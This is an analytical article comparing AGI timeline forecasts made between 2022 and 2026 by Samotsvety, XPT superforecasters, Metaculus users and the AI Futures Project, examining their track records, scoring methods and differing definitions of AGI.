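# AGI timelines from forecasters who follow AI closely, compared with those of generalist superforecasters

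## The forecasters and how their records are scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most human cognitive work. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and people who want an estimate often turn to forecasters with good records on other subjects. Their estimates differ by decades. In 2022 and 2023, accurate forecasters who followed machine learning closely expected AGI much sooner than did superforecasters, who had earned their reputation on questions about wars, elections and economies.

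The generalists may have given later dates because they knew too little about machine learning (the familiarity explanation), or the AI-focused groups may have given earlier dates because of who joined them and whose arguments they heard (the selection explanation). Both groups earned their reputations through scored predictions, so comparing them has to begin with what those scores measured.

### Superforecasters and the Brier score

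The term "superforecaster" comes from a US government experiment. Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at predicting hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea or a rise in the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won in all four years (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). The project recruited volunteers from around the world, scored their forecasts, and each year named the most accurate 2% superforecasters, who worked together in elite teams the following year.

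Some forecasters in any top 2% will have been lucky, but AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reviewed the project's data and found that luck was not the main reason for the superforecasters' success. About 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, and they were more accurate looking 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were looking 100 days ahead. Mellers and colleagues report that the better forecasters also scored higher on the project's tests of inductive reasoning, numerical reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge. The result for political knowledge gives the familiarity explanation some initial plausibility, since the questions were political. Superforecasters were not selected for their knowledge of machine learning.

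The original group has since grown into a business. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* describes a network of nearly 200 professionals that draws new members from the top performers on Good Judgment Open, a public site with more than 100,000 users.

IARPA judged its tournament by the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast probability is from what happened. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, write it as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's record is their average score over many questions, and lower is better. For example, a forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

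Under this rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she thinks the chance of rain is 70% and forecasts 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she forecasts 90% or 50% instead, it worsens to 0.25. In general, if p is the true probability and f is the forecast, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when f equals p. The second depends only on how uncertain the event is, so skill cannot reduce it. A raw Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were.

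An older version of the score adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. A 70% forecast of rain then scores 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it doesn't (Honner 2023, *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*). IARPA used the older version. In the tournament's second year, the best superforecaster scored 0.14 on it, while spreading probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

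### Samotsvety

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group that began as a team of three: Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland. They competed on CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting site that later became INFER. According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), by August 2022 a University of Maryland laboratory was running the program with a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and the questions covered science and technology trends as well as high-risk geopolitical events. Samotsvety thus built its reputation on questions somewhat closer to AI than IARPA's.

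INFER's leaderboards compare each forecaster's Brier score with the crowd's, which partly corrects for some questions being harder than others. A negative number means the forecaster beat the crowd. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists the results for the two seasons that established the group.

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | Foretell's Pro Forecasters | Members' individual places |
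|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not listed | 5th, 6th, 7th |
| 2021 | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 | 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th |

By September 2022 members also held the top four places on INFER's overall leaderboard.

A high score relative to the crowd means less when the crowd forecasts badly. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which a forecaster fills puppet accounts with bad predictions to make her real account look better, and treats this as a flaw in how such platforms hand out rewards. Samotsvety's opponents, however, included Foretell's Pro Forecasters, 50 people whom the site paid monthly. Most of them had done well in Foretell's first season, and a few had ranked highly elsewhere (Pineda, 2021, *Foretell’s Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02*).

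Samotsvety's margin of victory is harder to interpret than the win itself. Its score of −3.259 must be a running total, because nobody can beat the crowd by more than 2 points on a single question. A running total grows with the number of questions a team answers as well as with its accuracy. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Samotsvety quotes on its home page, described the group as about twice as good as the next-best team. That ratio seems to come from an earlier copy of Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, which gave the 2021 scores as −2.43 and −1.039. On the later figures, the ratio would be nearly four. Neither ratio means that Samotsvety's errors were a half or a quarter the size of its rivals', because both compare how far each team beat the crowd without accounting for how accurate the crowd was.

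Scores on Good Judgment Open are a second measure, which depends less on how much someone forecasts. Twelve of the 16 people on Samotsvety's list report their Brier score there alongside the median. All twelve beat the median, with scores between 18% and 37% lower. Yagudin has 0.185 against 0.275, Sempere 0.206 against 0.29, and Lifland 0.23 against 0.301. These are almost certainly on the older scale from 0 to 2, since on the scale from 0 to 1 several of the medians would be worse than answering 50% to everything. Vidur Kapur's 0.276 is much higher than Yagudin's 0.185, but the median Kapur faced was 0.372, so he too was well ahead. Samotsvety invited most of its members because they already had strong records, so good scores were partly a condition of joining, which makes them weaker evidence about the group.

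In late 2022, when Samotsvety published its first set of AGI forecasts, Lifland described how the group had recruited its members. The founders invited people who had strong records and made sensible comments, mostly from Good Judgment Open and a few from INFER and Metaculus. They also added some strong forecasters through social connections, which Lifland wrote left the group "a bit more EA-skewed" than it would otherwise have been.

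"EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them regard advanced AI as one of the greatest risks facing humanity, and they were discussing when it might arrive well before the subject became mainstream. Samotsvety uses the label "highly engaged effective altruist" for members who were deeply involved in the movement before they joined the group. Six of the eleven people who contributed to the 2022 forecasts fit this label. Most of the other five had barely engaged with effective altruism before joining, though several of them became more involved afterward.

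Samotsvety and the superforecasters overlap. Eight of Samotsvety's 16 listed members are Good Judgment superforecasters, some of whom gained the title after the group formed. Another member, Molly Hickman, works as a data analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute, which has run the main surveys of superforecasters on AI. Strictly, a superforecaster is someone whom the Good Judgment Project or its successor company selected, but popular writing uses the word for anyone with a good forecasting record, as Alexander did for all of Samotsvety.

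When Samotsvety updated its AGI forecasts in January 2023, it warned that its track record came mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months. The superforecasters' record has the same limit, since events in the IARPA tournament also resolved "typically within 12 months", according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. Neither group therefore has a scored record over the time spans that AGI forecasts cover. According to AI Impacts, geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much less so at five, ten or twenty.

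The records still have some value. AI Impacts argues that the habits of good forecasters look like general truth-finding skills, because people who did well on some questions tended to do well on others, across a fairly diverse set. The argument is reasonable, but it is as much a reason to listen to Samotsvety on AGI as to listen to superforecasters.

### What "Metaculus" can mean

Metaculus is a public forecasting site that has asked about AGI for years. Anyone with an account can take part. People who cite Metaculus's date for AGI nearly always mean the community prediction, which is the median of all users' latest forecasts, with newer forecasts given more weight. This method works well on ordinary questions, with a Brier score of 0.108 on those that resolved in 2021. Metaculus also used to compute a more elaborate forecast that weighted users by their past performance, but it scored only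 slightly better that year, at 0.107.

The Pro Forecasters are a much smaller group whom Metaculus pays to work on projects for clients such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. (They have no connection with the Pro Forecasters on Foretell.) To qualify, a candidate normally needs at least 75 resolved questions across several subjects, a year's experience, some of the best scores on the site and a history of clear written reasoning. In a reply to a critic, Metaculus said that the lowest count among current Pros was 176 resolved questions and the median was above 900. The extra selection seems to identify better forecasters, since the Pros were well ahead of the community prediction in the Metaculus results that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discussed in 2026.

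Many people rank high on Metaculus's leaderboards without ever working as Pros. "Top-ranked" can mean several things, because the site keeps separate rankings for accuracy against a fixed baseline, accuracy against other users, comments and question writing. Its accuracy scores also differ from Brier scores. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the baseline score is derived from the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than a square does. If two people gave 10% and 1% to something that then happened, their Brier scores would be 0.81 and 0.98, but the second person's logarithmic penalty would be twice the first's. A high accuracy ranking on Metaculus is therefore good evidence that someone avoids rash certainty, which is useful to know about a person who puts a high probability on AGI within a few years.

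Averaging only the top-ranked users' forecasts does not guarantee a better forecast than the community prediction. Top-ranked users are better forecasters, but a smaller group has fewer independent errors to cancel out. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* describes this trade-off using Metaculus data.

These groups overlap with Samotsvety and effective altruism. Lifland came first in one Metaculus tournament and second in another, Pablo Stafforini has won two, and Juan Cambeiro has worked for Metaculus as an analyst. Peter Wildeford, one of the Pros whom Metaculus profiles, runs an AI policy institute and co-founded Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism. Wildeford asked Lifland, in a comment on a book review, whether Samotsvety would publish its AI timelines. Metaculus lists effective altruism and AI among its main subject areas. One of its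 two founders, Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology.

### How much Samotsvety knew about AI in 2022

The familiarity explanation holds only if the AI-focused forecasters knew something that generalists did not. Samotsvety's forecasters did know more about AI as a group, but the difference was smaller than "AI-focused" suggests. About five of the eleven forecasters in 2022 had what Samotsvety called "some level of AI expertise". Lifland, for example, spent his last year as an undergraduate doing research on adversarial robustness, the study of how AI models cope with inputs designed to fool them. He then worked at Ought, an organisation that applied AI to open-ended reasoning. Alex Lyzhov was a doctoral student in machine learning at New York University. Other members came from public health, finance, economics and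 philosophy.

Nearly all of them had read *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, or had skimmed it or watched a presentation of it if they were short of time. The group discussed the report section by section over a few weekly meetings. Carlsmith asks whether AI systems capable of planning and strategy would seek power over people and how likely this is to end in catastrophe by 2070. When such systems might arrive is only one step in his argument. A forecaster who worked through the report would get to know the case for worrying about AI quite well, but would learn rather less about how machine learning works or how fast it was improving.

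Lifland still thought this preparation set the group apart. He guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting on AI at Metaculus had done comparable reading, and gave that as his main reason for putting little weight on the community prediction. He blamed the site's incentives, which he thought encouraged shallow forecasts on many questions. His 20% figure was not based on a count, and he was comparing his own team with a rival source.

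By January 2023, Samotsvety's members had spent what the group described as significant time using state-of-the-art AI systems, and had watched other people build new applications on them. They listed this among their reasons for forecasting somewhat earlier dates for AGI than they had in 2022. The 2022 forecast gave AGI about a one-in-three chance within 20 years, and came from a group in which roughly half the members had no technical background in AI.

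## What each group has forecast since 2022

In September 2022, Samotsvety gave AGI a one-in-three chance of arriving within 20 years. At the end of October, a group of superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) finalized their forecasts, which gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) sets out the tournament's AGI results.

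The table lists the main forecasts in date order. It includes two readings of Metaculus's community prediction and one forecast, from November 2026, by the AI Futures Project, a research organisation where Eli Lifland of Samotsvety now works. The milestones differ from row to row, and the one in the last row is narrower than AGI.

| Date | Group | Forecasters | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
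| September 2022 | Samotsvety | 11 | AI that can replace human labor, or changes the world as much | 32% within 20 years, 73% by 2100 |
| October 2022 | XPT superforecasters | 27–32 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| October 2022 | XPT superforecasters | 32–34 | "Advanced AI" that passes four tests | Median 2060 |
| October 2022 | Metaculus community | not given | "General AI" that passes four harder tests | Median 2040 |
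| November 2022 to February 2023 | XPT superforecasters | 78 | AI that can replace human labor, or changes the world as much | 13% by 2070 |
| January 2023 | Samotsvety | 8 | AI that passes a demanding Turing test | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050, 81% by 2100; mean median 2041 |
| Mid-2026 | Metaculus community | about 1,900 | "General AI" | Median November 2030 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | 6 authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

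### Samotsvety in September 2022

Samotsvety made its first AGI forecasts partly because the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, asked for them. The eleven members who answered disagreed widely, with answers ranging from 10% to 70% on the 20-year question and from 45% to 80% for 2100. Samotsvety removed the highest and lowest answers and combined the other nine by converting each probability to odds, taking the geometric mean and converting the result back to a probability. The 32% therefore describes the middle of the group, and several members may have held quite different views.

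The 73% for 2100 allows for a catastrophe that stops AI research before anyone builds AGI. Samotsvety's members also forecast "transformative AI", a closely related milestone, assuming no such catastrophe came first, and their combined forecast was 81% by 2100. Some of the difference may come from the change of milestone. The members had no time to write up their reasons, so outsiders can't tell which arguments persuaded them.

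### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the XPT, 169 forecasters worked on existential and catastrophic risks for four months. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while some other accounts give 89 superforecasters. The discrepancy matters little for the AGI forecasts because only about 30 superforecasters answered each AGI question.

Over four stages, participants worked in teams and then revised their forecasts. Each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good summaries. They wanted participants to persuade each other as well as to be accurate.

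The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate answers, so for long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If participants cannot coordinate, working out the truth may be their best way to guess each other's answers. But reciprocal scoring also gives them a reason to stay close to the consensus they expect.

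One AGI question was how likely Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, was to affirm that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Another question was when someone would build an "advanced AI" that could pass four tests. The superforecasters' median year was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, so a typical superforecaster saw only about a 5% chance of even this milestone before 2035. The experts, who included specialists in nuclear and biological risks as well as in AI, gave a median of 2046.

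Superforecasters' estimates converged during the tournament. The standard deviation fell by 38% on the date of advanced AI and by 42% on the Bostrom question. Among the AI specialists, it rose by 35% on the first question, which only nine of them answered, and by 207% on the second, which only five answered. The superforecasters may have converged because they found the same arguments convincing, but reciprocal scoring could also have produced some of the agreement, so it is weak evidence that they were right.

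After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers surveyed participants about AGI more directly. The survey had no teamwork or reward for accuracy, but more people answered it. The 78 superforecasters who responded gave a median probability of 13% for AGI by 2070, under almost the same definition that Samotsvety had used in September.

A forecast of 13% by 2070 is hard to reconcile with superforecasters' earlier answers about Bostrom. Interpolating linearly between those answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070. About 38% of the superforecasters surveyed also agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070.

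Their answers about economic growth were inconsistent, and differences in definitions cannot explain why. They gave a median probability of 3.8% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but 3% that it would do so by 2100. The median for 2100 could be lower only if at least some respondents gave 2100 a lower probability than 2070. Those respondents contradicted themselves, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, perhaps because they spent little time on each question.

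The 2060 median that people often quote as the superforecasters' AGI timeline is the earliest of several dates they implied. Their answers about Bostrom put the median in the second half of the century, around 2077 by linear interpolation, and the survey put it later than 2070. All the tournament forecasts were made before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

### Samotsvety in January 2023

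Samotsvety updated its AGI forecasts on January 21, 2023, at the request of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Eight members gave forecasts. The table lists their forecasts by median year and keeps Samotsvety's labels, which skip F2.

| Forecaster | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2034 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2035 |
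| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2037 |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2037 |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2039 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2039 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2050 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |

The group's headline year of 2041 is the mean of these eight medians. It is later than six of them because F8 and F9 raise it, and the median of the eight is 2038. The averaging method makes less difference to the probabilities. For 2030, the simple mean is 31% and the geometric mean of odds gives 30%.

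On average, Samotsvety's members gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026. Even the member most skeptical of near-term AGI gave it a 20% chance by 2030, while the XPT superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by then.

Forecasters who expected AGI earlier were not always more confident that it would arrive this century. F1 had the earliest median but gave only a 78% chance of AGI by 2100, while F4, whose median was five years later, gave 93%. F1 and F6 put the chance that AGI would ever arrive at between 80% and 90%, because they thought some other catastrophe might permanently prevent it. They therefore could not name a year by which AGI was 90% likely.

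In September, the group gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving in the two decades to late 2042. In January, it gave almost the same chance for the eight years to 2030. The change of definition may explain part of this shift, but changes in membership probably explain little, since nearly the same people took part both times.

Samotsvety attributed the change partly to a different way of thinking. Some members still gave considerable weight to base rates such as Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures so far. After *n* years without AGI, the estimated chance of AGI within the next *k* years is *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1). If the count starts in 1956, when the field of AI got its name, the chance is about 11% by 2030 and 29% by 2050, compared with the group's own forecasts of 31% and 63%.

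Most of the difference had to come from members' views about AI itself, which they said they now relied on more. They tried to picture progress year by year and asked what might slow it down. One possibility was a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. They thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without such a conflict.

Samotsvety does not appear to have published a group forecast for AGI since January 2023. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that includes Metaculus data from February 2026, still relies on that forecast. The review gives the chance of AGI by 2030 as about 28%, slightly below the 31% in Samotsvety's own table. People who cite Samotsvety's AGI timeline in late 2026 are therefore using a forecast that is nearly four years old.

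### Metaculus from 2022 to 2026

Metaculus's forecasts, unlike Samotsvety's, change continuously. Its main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires one system to pass four tests, including a robotics task. Another Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, has easier tests and does not involve robots. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast in 2020 was that general AI was about 50 years away.

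The forecasts below come from different dates. The lower and upper quartiles are the years by which the community gave general AI a 25% and a 75% chance of arriving.

| Reading | Weakly general AI, median | General AI, median | General AI, quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | – |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
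| October 2025 | – | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| First half of 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved about eight years earlier between the end of 2022, when Hadshar recorded it, and December 2024. By February 2025 it had moved almost two more years earlier, but by October 2025 it had moved more than three years later. It was still in 2033 in the first half of 2026. The newest available forecast, from mid-2026, is November 2030, only seven months later than the February 2025 forecast.

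Because of these swings, comparing a single Metaculus reading with another group's forecast is risky. The gap between the XPT's forecast of 2060 and the Metaculus figure was 30 years using the February 2025 reading and 27 using the October 2025 reading. In October 2022, when both groups were forecasting at the same time, the gap was 20 years.

The median forecast for weakly general AI, which involves the easier tests, has hardly changed, from 2028 in 2022 to September 2027 in mid-2026. But forecasters came to expect AI to pass the harder tests much sooner than they had thought, so the gap between the two medians shrank from 12 years to about three.

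The community prediction combines the forecasts of everyone who answers, so these figures do not show what Metaculus's best forecasters expect. The question pages have no separate figure for the Pro Forecasters or the top-ranked users. Evidence about them has to come from individuals who publish their own views.

One such individual is Peter Wildeford, the Metaculus Pro who had asked Samotsvety for its timelines. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, tracked his published forecasts and those of other well-known AI researchers and forecasters in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026). It used the same milestone for everyone, the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Wildeford moved his date later during 2025, as did the Metaculus community. Benjamin Todd was the only person in the sample who moved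 his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier.

FutureSearch acknowledges that some people's definitions fit this milestone only loosely, and it rounded the forecasts to four points in time. Their common direction is still informative, because Metaculus users' forecasts moved the same way over the same period. But several of the forecasters read and discuss each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

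### Lifland and the AI Futures Project

Lifland is the Samotsvety founder whose views are easiest to follow after 2023. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his median dates for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2021 his median was 2060, and he generally assumed that people interested in AI and AI safety were biased toward early dates. By July 2022 his median had moved to 2050, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

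Lifland's median then fell to 2038 in January 2024 and to 2035 in the middle of that year. He does not remember exactly why he made the second change, but thinks it was partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Unexpectedly strong results on a test of AI research skills, along with early versions of his own model, lowered his median to 2032 by December.

In April 2025 Lifland and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. In this scenario, AI systems automate AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than any human by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher and does not appear on Samotsvety's list of members.

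*AI 2027* treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but many readers took the title to mean that AGI would probably arrive by then. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, each nearby year a little less, and the decades after that a long tail, then 2027 is the most likely year even though they expect AGI will probably come later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explained that 2027 had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that Kokotajlo had moved to a later date before publication. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

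Over the rest of 2025 both men moved their dates later. Lifland moved his to 2033 in July, after correcting errors in the forecasting model and seeing evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. By November his date was 2035. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model in December and put full automation of coding about three to five years later, mainly because it included a smaller boost to AI research from AI systems that could not yet do all of the work. In January 2026 Lifland's AGI median was January 2035, and Kokotajlo's was December 2030.

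Kokotajlo and Lifland reversed direction within three months and moved their forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The term means an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Both forecasters' AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier.

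Much of this change came from revised assumptions about time horizons, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. After new results, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. On a simple exponential trend, that removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate.

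Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace human programmers, so in August the group added other methods. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. The simplest version assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the extra speed at five months, and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. The extra speed would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

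The result depends heavily on guesses. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly a lower bound for current uplift, whereas Anthropic's employees had reported about 4. If his other two guesses stayed the same, a current uplift of 4 would bring the date forward by about eight months. He also based his estimate of the doubling time partly on other researchers' opinions, including Lifland's, so the forecasts were not fully independent. The August dates were only slightly earlier than the April ones.

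The August update also changed what the dates meant. From then on, they were forecasts of when a milestone would arrive if development went as fast as was technically feasible. Samotsvety had not assumed this, and had allowed for a war over Taiwan. AI Futures Project dates from after August 2026 should therefore be somewhat earlier than forecasts of when the milestones will actually arrive, even from someone with the same views about the technology.

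Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their timelines much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they wrote on November 10 that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Before this update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, with a 50% chance of reaching the milestone before 2029.

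The biggest reason was a new report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model.

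An observation to which a model assigned such a low probability is a good reason to distrust the model, and several forecasts were also made without it. Extending the recent trend in AI systems' "research taste", their skill at choosing what to investigate, gave the summer or early fall of 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027. Extending the trend in how much faster employees said AI made them gave mid-2028.

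These methods agree fairly well on the date, but they draw on overlapping evidence, much of it from one company. METR was also uncertain about its central estimate, and would not have been surprised by any rate between 1.3 and three times the historical one. The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modeling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

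This forecast is not a substitute for a new one from Samotsvety. Lifland belongs to both organisations, but the AI Futures Project is made up of specialists in the future of AI, while Samotsvety invited most of its members because of their track records on other questions. The milestone also differs, since an AI system could replace the researchers at an AI company before it could do most other cognitive work.

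The closest equivalent to AGI in this forecast is an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Individual authors' estimates of the chance that it would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. By comparison, the median forecast for AGI among experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* was 2050.

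## How much of the gap comes from different questions, dates and averaging

The 2050 median comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. The AI Futures Project was answering a different question when it gave its seemingly much earlier forecast, a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. LEAP's panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming that this would happen before 2100.

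The forecasts from 2022 and 2023 have similar mismatches, and someone could argue that the groups barely disagree. In September 2022, Samotsvety gave AGI a 73% chance of arriving by 2100. The next month, the XPT superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by the same year. On this view, the groups seem further apart on earlier dates only because their questions differed in difficulty, they answered on either side of ChatGPT's release, and they combined their answers in different ways.

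### What would count as AGI

| Forecast | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Samotsvety, September 2022, and XPT closing survey | Cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or AI transforms the world as much as that would |
| XPT, Bostrom question | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists |
| XPT, "advanced AI" | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers questions across many fields, solves interview-level programming problems, and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play |
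| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes an easier Turing test, a test of common-sense language understanding and a school mathematics exam, and learns *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a knowledge test and a programming test, and assembles a complicated model car |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | An AI passes an adversarial Turing test against a well-informed person who can consult experts |
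| LEAP, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work |

Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast used an "adversarial" Turing test, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine. The AI would compete against someone who knows more than 95% of people do, and it would pass if at least half the judges rated it more human than at least a third of the human participants. Judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable, so Samotsvety told members to follow the definition "in spirit". This avoided some silly results, but outsiders can't tell exactly what each member was forecasting.

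The definitions also treat physical work differently. An AI that fully replaces human labor must do the work of builders and nurses. LEAP's definition excludes physical work, and Metaculus's general AI needs only one demonstration of it. According to the resolution criteria reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a robot must follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or an equivalent. Forecasters who expect robotics to lag behind other kinds of AI should therefore give different dates for these milestones.

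On Metaculus, the choice of milestone changes the forecast by several years. In late October 2025, users expected weakly general AI in October 2027 and general AI in June 2033.

But allowing for the different milestones makes the gap between Metaculus and the XPT larger. The XPT's "advanced AI" must pass essentially the same tests as Metaculus's general AI, except that the video game replaces the model car. Hadshar therefore ranks it as harder than weakly general AI and easier than general AI. In October 2022, Metaculus's medians for those two milestones were 2028 and 2040, so its users would presumably have dated the XPT's milestone between them. The superforecasters' median was 2060, which puts the gap between 20 and 32 years.

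At least one XPT team noted in its written summary, which Hadshar quotes, that the XPT milestone was easier than the one in Metaculus's general AI question, whose median forecast was 2043 at the time. The team still expected a later date because it thought Metaculus users were underestimating how hard it would be to build one system that could do several different things. Better question wording would not have removed this disagreement about AI.

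Another XPT team pointed out that developers might not bother to prove that their system could play *Montezuma's Revenge*. If so, the 2060 median partly reflects a delay between building a capable system and demonstrating it. But Metaculus's questions also require someone to test the system, and its users still gave much earlier dates.

The Bostrom question adds another kind of delay, because Bostrom has to be convinced. One team listed the difficulty of convincing him as a reason the event might never happen. Suppose the superforecasters agreed with Samotsvety about the technology and differed only because they expected Bostrom to be slow. Samotsvety gave a 32% chance by late 2042. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 puts them at 32% around 2061. They would therefore have to expect Bostrom to take about 18 years to recognize that machines could do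 everyone's job, which seems implausible for someone so familiar with the subject.

### The closest like-for-like comparison

The best comparison is between Samotsvety's September 2022 forecast and the survey that closed the XPT, because they used almost the same definition of AGI. Samotsvety used the FTX Foundation's definition, which was AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap, full substitutes for human labor would. The XPT survey's definition also included the substitutes themselves.

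Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years. The median forecast among the 78 superforecasters was 13% by 2070, less than half that probability even though the deadline was 28 years later.

Comparing the forecasts on the same dates requires some interpolation. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in each year up to 2070, given that it had not arrived already, a 13% chance over 48 years would imply about 6% over the first 20. The table also includes the Bostrom question, and "about" marks interpolated figures.

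| AGI by | Samotsvety, September 2022 | XPT closing survey | XPT, Bostrom question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2042 | 32% | about 6% | about 13% |
| 2070 | about 52% | 13% | about 42% |
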